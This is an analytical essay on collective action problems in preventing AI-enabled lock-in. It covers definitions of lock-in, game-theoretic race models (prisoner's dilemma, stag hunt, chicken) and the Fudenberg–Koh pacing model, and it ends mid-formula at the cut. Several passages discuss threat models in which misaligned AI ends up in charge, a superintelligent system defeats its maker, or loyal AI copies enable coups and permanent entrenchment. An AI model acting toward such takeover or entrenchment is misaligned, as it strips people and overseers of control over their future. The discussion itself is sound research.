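# Collective action problems in preventing AI-enabled lock-in

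## What lock-in is and why opposing it may not prevent it

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, because some power, institution or set of values has become very hard to dislodge. Advanced artificial intelligence might let a government, a company or a single ruler cause lock-in. Most people would presumably dislike the result, and so would most of the powerful, since only a few of them could end up in control. But groups often fail to get what nearly all their members want. Social scientists call this a collective action problem when each party, acting on its own incentives or fears, helps produce a result that most or all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

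### The definition

The fullest account of lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A feature of the distant future, such as whether people still choose their governments, locks in on the date when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out becomes much smaller, leaving only a few possibilities with more than a trivial probability. These probabilities are those of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, so people could live through a lock-in without noticing it.

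Under this definition, a society can be locked in while it is still changing, as long as the range of places it might end up has narrowed. Other outcomes need not be impossible. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because what is possible depends on who has which options. The philosopher William MacAskill, who adopts their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points to rulers who could reform their society but never will. He considers such rulers a central case, which a definition based on impossibility would miss.

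The definition also covers both good and bad outcomes. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so would a permanent guarantee of basic rights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge as a drawback that their wording does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's opinions forever from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for a long time and is still open to argument.

Their narrower term, global value lock-in, means that all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and that it is very unlikely any of them will adopt values from outside that set. They reserve the term for cases that last at least millions of years. Entrenchment, which is common among leaders, is any step by which an actor makes its own power or values harder to remove, whether or not lock-in follows.

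### What has ended regimes, and what AI might change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that AGI would make extreme stability possible for those who wanted it, and say little about how likely anyone is to try. They ask why states have failed to last and whether each reason would still apply once AGI exists.

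Rulers die, and their successors have their own ideas, though it is unclear how much this matters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would gain only about four years in office if ageing disappeared. Both can be true, because most dictators fall before old age can remove them, but when a regime outlives its founder, its doctrine shifts at the handover. An AI system need not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the army and the police with copies.

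Institutions also copy themselves imperfectly. A constitution or a scripture can survive word for word, but the people who wrote it are not there to say how it applies to a case they never foresaw. A digitally stored mind could answer such questions, and keeping it intact would be relatively easy because computers can correct their own errors. If three copies of a file each have a one in a thousand chance of a fault in a given place, and the faults are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong about three times in a million. Adding more copies reduces that rate exponentially.

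Error correction cannot stop a mind from changing because it has learned something. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat this drift as the less certain part of their case. They propose starting fresh copies of the original system, briefing them in different ways, and letting them overrule systems that have been running for years. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, interpret the US Constitution. An institution that feared drift enough could also forbid the enquiries likely to cause it, including philosophy.

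Every ruler so far has also needed an inner circle of officials, officers and other insiders whose cooperation keeps the regime going, and many coups succeed because soldiers launch them or stand aside. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, there would be nobody in those roles to launch a coup or stand aside during one. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI supporters than from human ones.

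*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the reverse, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run. A ruler can jail a disloyal colonel, but prison can't deter a program, which has none of the fears and attachments that keep people in line. The paper therefore concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty. It adds that automation would leave the ruler with a mass of redundant and resentful citizens. The first point is a good objection to controlling AI by threats, but the case for lock-in assumes instead that builders could design and test systems until they reliably pursued the intended goal. That problem, known as alignment, is unsolved. If it stays unsolved, the ruler is in trouble, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned AI systems would then end up in charge, which would not free the citizens either. The number of resentful citizens would also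 matter less if machines did the policing.

### Outside rivals, and Hanson's objection

A government with total control at home can still face attack from abroad. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky reviews the things that have stopped past rulers from freezing their societies and finds that, of these, technology seems least likely to remove rivalry between societies.

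In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality would not be enough to produce lock-in. It gives nobody control of the world, since immortals could still compete with each other. It doesn't fix anyone's values either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values can still change, and software, which never dies, "consistently rots". Lock-in would therefore require a single power that somehow keeps its values stable and imposes them everywhere. The only scenario Hanson finds remotely adequate to produce such a power is one in which a single AI system very quickly outgrows the combined abilities of humanity, and he doubts that this will happen.

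In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains why he expects a world government to decay. As programmers patch a large program, its parts grow more entangled and each further change takes more work, until someone throws it away and starts again. Legal codes grow more tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson uses these analogies more to raise the question of whether a global government would decay than to answer it. They also describe systems that decay while trying to keep up with a changing world. Hanson qualifies his argument in a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, where he argues that once innovation runs out, a world government would no longer need to be flexible, only to maintain its capacities and its control. He now considers a stable, restrictive world government the biggest long-run obstacle to humanity's spread to the stars.

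A few stable powers could produce lock-in even if none of them came to dominate the others. MacAskill points out that a country could use AGI to entrench its regime at home, and that the regime could last indefinitely if the country kept a secure share of world power. Karnofsky suggests that it might keep that share if the major powers divided up territory and committed themselves to leaving each other alone, or if defence turned out to be much easier than attack. Three or four such regimes would meet the definition of global value lock-in, which covers all powerful actors and does not require there to be only one. The assumption about defence is the weakest part of this argument, because the defender would need a lasting advantage, and nobody knows whether advanced technology would provide one. MacAskill concedes that castles and trenches favoured the defender only until attackers found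 a way past them.

### Why common opposition may not be enough

Suppose lock-in is feasible and nearly everyone would rather avoid it. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this shared interest as a reason for hope, since even most powerful people stand to lose out to a rival. It also warns that people may fail to act on the interest, because events move too fast to follow or because someone is working to hide them. An older difficulty would remain even if everyone understood the situation perfectly.

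Preventing lock-in is close to what economists call a public good, something whose benefits reach everybody, including those who did nothing to provide it. If one government pays for inspections that catch a company building secret loyalties into its AI models, people everywhere are a little safer, and the government cannot send them a bill. Each party therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. (An agreement to slow AI development would be one contribution to this good, but only one. A country could develop AI at full speed and still forbid its army to use systems loyal to the president in person.)

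A standard laboratory game shows how free riding works. Four people receive 10 tokens each and decide in secret how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with 20. But a token in the pot returns only half a token to the person who gave it. Someone who keeps all 10 while the other three give theirs ends up with 25, and the givers with 15. Keeping tokens earns more whatever the others do, so four selfish players all keep theirs and leave with 10 each. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium because no player can do better by changing only their own choice, even though all four would do better if everyone gave.

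Suppose instead that the pot pays out only if all four players put in everything, in which case each again receives 20, and that otherwise the tokens are lost. Free riding no longer brings any gain, because a player who expects the others to give does better by giving too. But a player who expects even one of them to hold back does better by keeping the 10. Everyone giving and nobody giving are both equilibria, so a group can get stuck with nobody giving, even though no member wants to free ride, because the players lack assurance that the others will give. Giving is worth the risk only if the chance that all three others give is above one half. If they decide independently, each of them must be about 79% likely to give. In a group of twenty, each must be about 96% likely.

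Free riding and lack of assurance call for different solutions. Free riders need different incentives, such as a penalty. People who lack only assurance may need only good information about each other, or a pledge that binds each signer once enough others have signed. Theorists disagree about which situation rival powers are in, and they model it with three simple games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Some actors, such as a ruler who wants lock-in, fit neither description. In that case, the people who would have to stop the ruler face the collective action problem.

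Coordination problems can also make lock-in harder to achieve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that getting other actors to agree is a significantly larger obstacle to building a permanent order than the expense. They add that AI might remove this obstacle, since parties who distrust each other could jointly build AI systems to enforce an agreement, whether it prevents lock-in or creates it.

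### Rival powers, and insiders facing a ruler

The problem arises at two levels, and one is between rival powers, whether states or companies. Each may prefer that nobody entrench their power, yet fear that a rival will do it first, and so take steps to entrench its own. This is called defensive entrenchment, and a position meant to last a few years may become permanent. The parties are few and powerful and can negotiate openly, but no authority above them can enforce their promises.

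Inside a regime, the people who would have to act together are the inner circle and the wider public. They are many, individually weak, and usually watched. A general would refuse an unlawful order if the other generals did, but has to guess what they think because asking them is dangerous. AI could make the generals' refusal irrelevant by replacing them with machines, so anything they do together has to happen before then.

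Rivalry between countries can make it harder to resist the concentration of power within one. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under one secret council. When the president later proposes to block a merger that would strengthen the company behind the council's AI systems, the council forecasts that China will overtake the US, and the proposal fails. China is a real rival in the story, but the rivalry also gives insiders a reason not to resist.

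### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed AI-enabled lock-in, and it is hard to see how anyone could. AGI in the sense above does not yet exist, and lock-in is a claim about the far future. Ten years into a stable regime, an observer would see much the same thing whether it was going to last for ever or collapse the next year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Anyone could check the loss of influence at the time, but not whether it was permanent. *Here Are The Pathways*, by a researcher who spent a year on the subject while founding an organisation devoted to it, concedes that even a precise definition "remains extremely hard to operationalise".

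Entrenchment is easier to see. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that already enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, and found the same features recurring in both, including pooled mass data and gaps in oversight. The systems did not have to be especially accurate or advanced to enable these practices. Tools for entrenchment therefore already exist, but it remains unclear whether better ones would make it permanent.

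All the other evidence is indirect. Formal models show what follows if the parties have certain payoffs and beliefs, but they cannot show that real governments have them. Experiments show whether real people cooperate, though for tiny stakes by comparison. The stakes were high enough in historical cases where rulers clung to office or states promised to forgo weapons. But those rulers all depended on human helpers, and AI might remove that dependence. Surveys and official statements record what people say they want, which is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. Engineers can assess whether one party could detect another's cheating with present tools, but the parties may not agree to use them. Policy designs describe arrangements that might hold, and most have not been tried.

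## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken as models of the problem

Two rival powers must each decide whether to hold back or entrench without knowing what the other will do. Both would do better if both held back than if both entrenched, but whether they hold back also depends on what each gets when only one entrenches. Game theorists sort the possibilities into a few standard games, three of which come up repeatedly in arguments about AI. Each number in the table is one power's payoff, and its rival faces the same numbers. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means an outcome the power prefers.

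| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This power entrenches, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| This power holds back, the rival entrenches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both entrench | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a power scores one point more by entrenching, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival entrenches. Both powers therefore entrench and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

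In the stag hunt, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but any of whom may run off after a hare. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back yields 3q on average and entrenching yields 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above 1/2.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves first. A power does best to entrench if it expects its rival to yield, but if it expects its rival to entrench, it does better to yield and get 1 than to clash and get 0. In equilibrium, one power can entrench while the other yields, but the game doesn't determine which. If they cannot tell who will yield, there is also an equilibrium in which each entrenches half the time. They then clash one time in four, and each gets 2 on average.

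### What decides the game

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the payoff for entrenching alone. That payoff is very high if a few months' lead lets a power disarm its rival for good, and lower if the rival can catch up or copy the technology. It also depends on what the power wants. A government that hopes to run the world will prefer domination to an open future, while one that mainly fears domination by others has less to gain and may worry about what its own leaders would do with so much power.

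Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that each side would rather submit than clash. A standoff between two fortified regimes may be a prisoner's dilemma, since each may prefer it to submission. The game becomes chicken if the clash would be a war fought with AI-designed weapons, which may be worse for each side than submitting.

Most published models are about racing to build advanced AI rather than entrenching, but they show how payoffs of this kind combine. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents one of the simplest. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops from 1/2 to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs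 fall by c, which represents dangers such as accident, misuse and war.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c from the shared danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 12 and a stag hunt if c is more than 12.

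Chicken cannot arise in this model because the second country to accelerate adds no danger beyond what the first created. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the second country might make catastrophe more likely. If the first country added less than 12 to the danger and the second added more than 12, the game would be chicken, with each country wanting to accelerate only if the other didn't.

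Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. They assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about what winning requires, their formulas imply that both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other were racing. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint is easier when victory is less decisive. If the states are unequal, there are also cases in which the leader pauses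 and the laggard tries to overtake it.

### A remedy for each game

Powers in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement to keep them from entrenching. Trust does not help, because a power gains by entrenching even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, a penalty of more than one point for entrenching makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

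In a stag hunt, the powers need assurance that the others will cooperate. Inspections can provide it, and so can conduct that a power bent on domination would lose too much by imitating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models such signals. In the model, a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage tries to avert a preventive attack by showing that it would not use that advantage against its rival's sovereignty. The signal it sends affects how much it would later gain by exploiting its advantage, so it could reassure the rival by reducing that gain in advance.

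Reassurance can backfire in chicken, because a power that knows its rival will yield has a strong reason to entrench itself. Each power gains by visibly committing itself first, so that the other has to give way. A government might do this by handing its forces to AI systems that it cannot recall. If two governments do this before either learns of the other's move, they get the clash both wanted to avoid. The remedy is for governments to keep such steps reversible for as long as possible and to talk before taking them.

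Applying the wrong remedy can do damage. Suppose two powers are in a stag hunt but their advisers think it is a prisoner's dilemma. The advisers will dismiss talks as naive and recommend entrenching first. When one power does so, the other will sensibly entrench too, and both sets of advisers will think they were right. If the powers are in a prisoner's dilemma and one government mistakes it for a stag hunt, it may open its laboratories to inspectors, convince its rival that it is holding back, and give the rival its best outcome. A government that mistakes chicken for a prisoner's dilemma may threaten to match any entrenchment, but it would not want to carry out the threat, since matching has a payoff of 0 and yielding has a payoff of 1.

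### Why permanence weakens retaliation

Rivals usually meet more than once, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the threat of retaliation can replace an outside enforcer. Suppose both powers hold back until one entrenches, after which both entrench in every later round. Suppose also that each power values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. Economists call d the discount factor, and a patient power has a d close to 1.

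A power that keeps holding back gets 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A power that entrenches now gets 4 once and 1 per round after that, which is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that restraint lasts if

3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d,

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. Even rather impatient powers would hold back.

This assumes that the victim can still retaliate, and an entrenchment that leads to lock-in may leave it unable to. The following extension is a simple illustration, not a result from the literature. Let entrenching alone disable the rival for good with probability s. If it succeeds, the entrencher goes on getting 4 in every later round. If it fails, the rival retaliates and both get 1 per round from then on. Restraint now lasts if

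3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d[4s + (1 − s)].

The right-hand side equals 4 − 3d(1 − s), so the condition becomes d(1 − s) ≥ 1/3. If the first move has an even chance of disabling the rival (s = 1/2), d must be at least 2/3. If s is above 2/3, the condition cannot be met, however patient the powers are, because d cannot exceed 1. A more patient power gives more weight to future retaliation, but also to the years it would rule if its first move succeeded.

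Permanence also raises the trust that a stag hunt requires. A power that can recover from betrayal loses little by trying restraint for a round. Suppose a power's rival will either entrench throughout or hold back until provoked. With the stag-hunt payoffs and the same assumptions about disabling, the power should hold back if the chance of the latter is above (1 − d(1 − s))/2. For d = 0.9, the required chance is 5% if entrenchment never disables anyone and 50% if it always does.

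*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash making a similar point about retaliation. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its enemies can strike back if it does. Ash thinks building AGI is the same act as firing it, and that a country that didn't build it would have nothing to fire in return. In the terms used above, Ash thinks s is close to 1. For this to be true against a nuclear-armed rival, AI would have to neutralise the rival's missiles and submarines before they were used, and nobody knows whether it could.

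Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated race that ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If those returns are higher when both hold back than when both accelerate, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat of retaliation can keep both countries at the baseline pace. The threat fails if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both know which round will be the last. Both accelerate in the last round because neither can be punished afterward. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

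In the one-round model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first each make the competition worse. Root finds that cooperation could become possible when the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misalignment.

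### The dispute over which game applies

People who see a true prisoner's dilemma stress what the winner gets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a state a few months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently. He expects any arms control agreement to be very unstable, because breaking out of it would be easy and tempting. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument with a formula that defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, work on alignment slows capability growth, so both countries cut it to the minimum. That result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that harms both countries.

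*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) states the conditions more carefully. AI development is a dilemma if defecting pays more whatever the others do, and if everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. Dasdan used a computer to prove that these conditions produce a single bad equilibrium. No proof can establish whether real governments and companies meet the conditions, so that requires a separate judgement.

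The opposing camp stresses the risk to the racers themselves. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace starts from an arms race in which building costs 1 and a lone builder takes 10 from the other side, then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each side 10. She works through a 50% chance of destruction, at which each player wants to copy the other. The same payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma if the chance is below 45%, and neither player wants to build if it is above 90%.

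*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* generalises the argument. If p is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, building alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − p) times the value of winning exceeds p times the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once p passes 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side.

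But how bad losing would be does affect how much a country needs to trust its rival. At a risk just above 10%, it would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. At 20%, the essay's payoffs imply that it would need to be about 44% confident if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 80% confident if losing is as bad as disaster. So showing that the game is a stag hunt does not show that restraint is likely.

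Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most detailed case for treating the race as a problem of trust. Advocates of an American race to ASI assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, but contend that they make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

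A rival that saw such a weapon coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. It might refrain if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. ASI would be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. A system able to defeat foreign armies could also defeat its maker. Whoever controlled the system would gain the same advantage over their own country, so a successful American project could end the democracy it was supposed to defend, for instance by making a coup much easier.

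Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint even to winning alone, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another term for the stag hunt. In their example, the payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two figures, which would not give the game they describe.) With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 1/9. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

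In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The two examples differ mainly in how bad it is to hold back alone, compared with what mutual restraint offers. If defeat is permanent, the 90% figure seems more realistic, and verification would have to be good.

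Their argument about power at home bears most directly on lock-in, but it applies differently to citizens and leaders. Citizens lose if their president acquires unchecked power, but the president may regard that power as a benefit.

Much of the case for a stag hunt also depends on the fear of losing control of AI. If engineers solved alignment, that danger would vanish, and both Grace's payoffs and those in the 2026 essay would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Better technical safety could therefore make defensive entrenchment more tempting. A power that fully trusted its AI systems would still have reasons to hold back, including the risk of war, distrust of its own leaders and whatever value it put on an open future. The strength of these reasons will vary between governments, so no single game is likely to fit every pair of rivals.

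Rivals may also be in a game called deadlock, where there is no dilemma because each side prefers both defecting to both holding back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which each round has this structure. Each side gets 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Over the whole race, each gets 59 if both play safe and 68 if both play unsafe, before counting the accumulated risk of losing everything. Once that risk exceeds about 13%, both do better if both play safe, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma. Leaders who look only a year ahead could miss this change. Two autocrats who would rather be secure at home than live in an open world might be in deadlock permanently, and their subjects would then be the ones facing the collective action problem.

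### More than two powers, and misread payoffs

Adding powers usually makes restraint harder. Dasdan recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's point that if each actor bears only its share of the harm it causes, that share shrinks as the group grows, while the gain from defecting stays the same. In a stag hunt, each extra rival is another that might entrench itself, so a power needs more confidence in each one before it holds back, as in the game with the common pot. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to narrow the range of conditions in which a moratorium suits everyone.

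States often care about their position relative to others as well as their own gains. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. One reason is that a deal that slightly favours a partner may still improve a state's position against everyone else. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, published the same year, links the concern to the constraints states face rather than treating it as a fixed preference. AI might change those constraints. If one power could use a modest lead to subjugate all the others, each state would have reason to worry about its relative position however many rivals it had.

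Powers may also be wrong about each other's payoffs. With the stag-hunt numbers in the table, two governments that both prefer an open future will still entrench if each thinks it more likely than not that the other wants to dominate. A government could even be sure that its rival prefers an open future and still entrench, because it believes the rival suspects it of wanting to dominate. Abraham and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks.

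Outside observers can make a similar mistake by inferring from a race between two countries that the race benefits them. Countries would also race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt without trust, or if both had misjudged the danger. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI powers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. An observer can infer from the hurry what each city believes about its horse, but not what is inside it.

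### What two-by-two games leave out

Different decisions within the same rivalry can be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and brinkmanship with chicken. Two countries could face all three in the same year. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a prize essay, the choice of game depends on the two sides' payoffs, so the game could change if the payoffs do.

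The choices are also rarely all or nothing. In a richer model that accompanies her 2022 essay, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and capability, and half of each side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into capability and is more likely to lock in terrible values if it wins. The other side still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. A table with only two choices could not have produced this conclusion, which Grace says is sensitive to the numbers.

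Two-by-two games also ignore timing. A power that expects to grow weaker may entrench itself now because it doubts others' promises about the future. Continuous-time models of races can include a delay before anyone discovers a breach.

Each player in these games is a whole country or company with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments also play games in domestic politics, where a ruling party may value winning the next election more than its country's long-term interest. A leader may even welcome a race with another country if it helps him take control of the army or the AI companies.

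Finally, "both hold back" could mean many different agreements, and the parties may disagree about which one they want. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon models cooperation in two stages, in which states first bargain over a deal and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in keeping it. Patience makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with those terms for longer. The stakes of this bargaining would be highest for an agreement meant to prevent lock-in permanently. Two powers could both want such an agreement, trust each other to keep it, and still spend years arguing over who gives up what.

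## Models of races with a shared danger and delayed detection

A race to build AI lasts for years, and each side can speed up or slow down after seeing what the other has done. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model such a race between two firms that care only about profit, where going too fast endangers both. Several heads of AI companies had already called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the two firms would pace without a government forcing them to.

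### How the model works

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can strike while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold.

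A firm's profit grows at rate a as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate b as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together, and that firms discount future profits at rate r. One of their examples uses a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, and the calculations below use these values unless otherwise stated.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

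### When firms race and when they pace

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race forever, their profits grow at a rate of a − b, or 1. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at g(a − b), or 0.5, and they face no hazard. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, each firm prefers mutual racing to mutual pacing, as in the two-by-two game called deadlock. Permanent pacing cannot then be an equilibrium, because either firm can secure at least the payoff from mutual racing by racing, whatever its rival does.

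Now suppose the rival will race no matter what. A leader that slows to the threshold speed gives up more, because its rival does not slow too. It loses (1 − g)a = 1 in growth, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1. The two cutoffs divide the model into three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
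| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 times present profit to each firm, and racing is worth about 0.345 times present profit.

Fudenberg and Koh show why one firm cannot end a race in this region just by slowing down. In their example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a leader at the threshold is 0.1 units ahead. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader avoids danger until then but loses its lead, and if the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race as well. Slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

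The loss is only about 1.5%, and it would become a gain if the rival began pacing once it had drawn level. By the same formulas, slowing down would then be worth about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival would pace is more than about 17%. Racing is an equilibrium here, but a modest amount of trust could be enough to end it. The leader would need more trust if it had a larger lead to give up or if the hazard were closer to the lower cutoff.

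The firms can also start pacing too late. If they are level but already above the threshold, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise both firms do better by racing on, even though they would have preferred to pace if they had started earlier.

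### How much danger the firms must face

Under a constant hazard, the lower cutoff means that firms will pace only if the rate at which racing would ruin them exceeds the growth they would give up. If racing made both firms' profits grow by 40% a year and pacing by 20%, the chance of ruin would have to be roughly 20% a year. Few people who worry about AI would want firms to wait for a danger that large before pacing. The threshold is so high because the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

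Faster progress on safety lowers the requirement because pacing firms give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because the greatest danger comes later in the race. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero, both firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

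In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms in their model race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes several assumptions that favour pacing. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, and a firm that falls behind can always catch up if the leader waits. Real companies disagree about how safe their systems are, and a firm could sincerely believe that it was below a threshold its rival thought it had passed. The paper also assumes that the threshold rises at the same rate however fast the firms go, which may work against pacing, since firms that slowed down might move some of their staff and computers to safety work.

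### How quickly cheating must come to light

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag, the time between one party breaking an agreement and the others finding out. In this version, a new system stays hidden for a fixed time L before it earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival.

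A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap. With a constant hazard of 0.9, secretly racing is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

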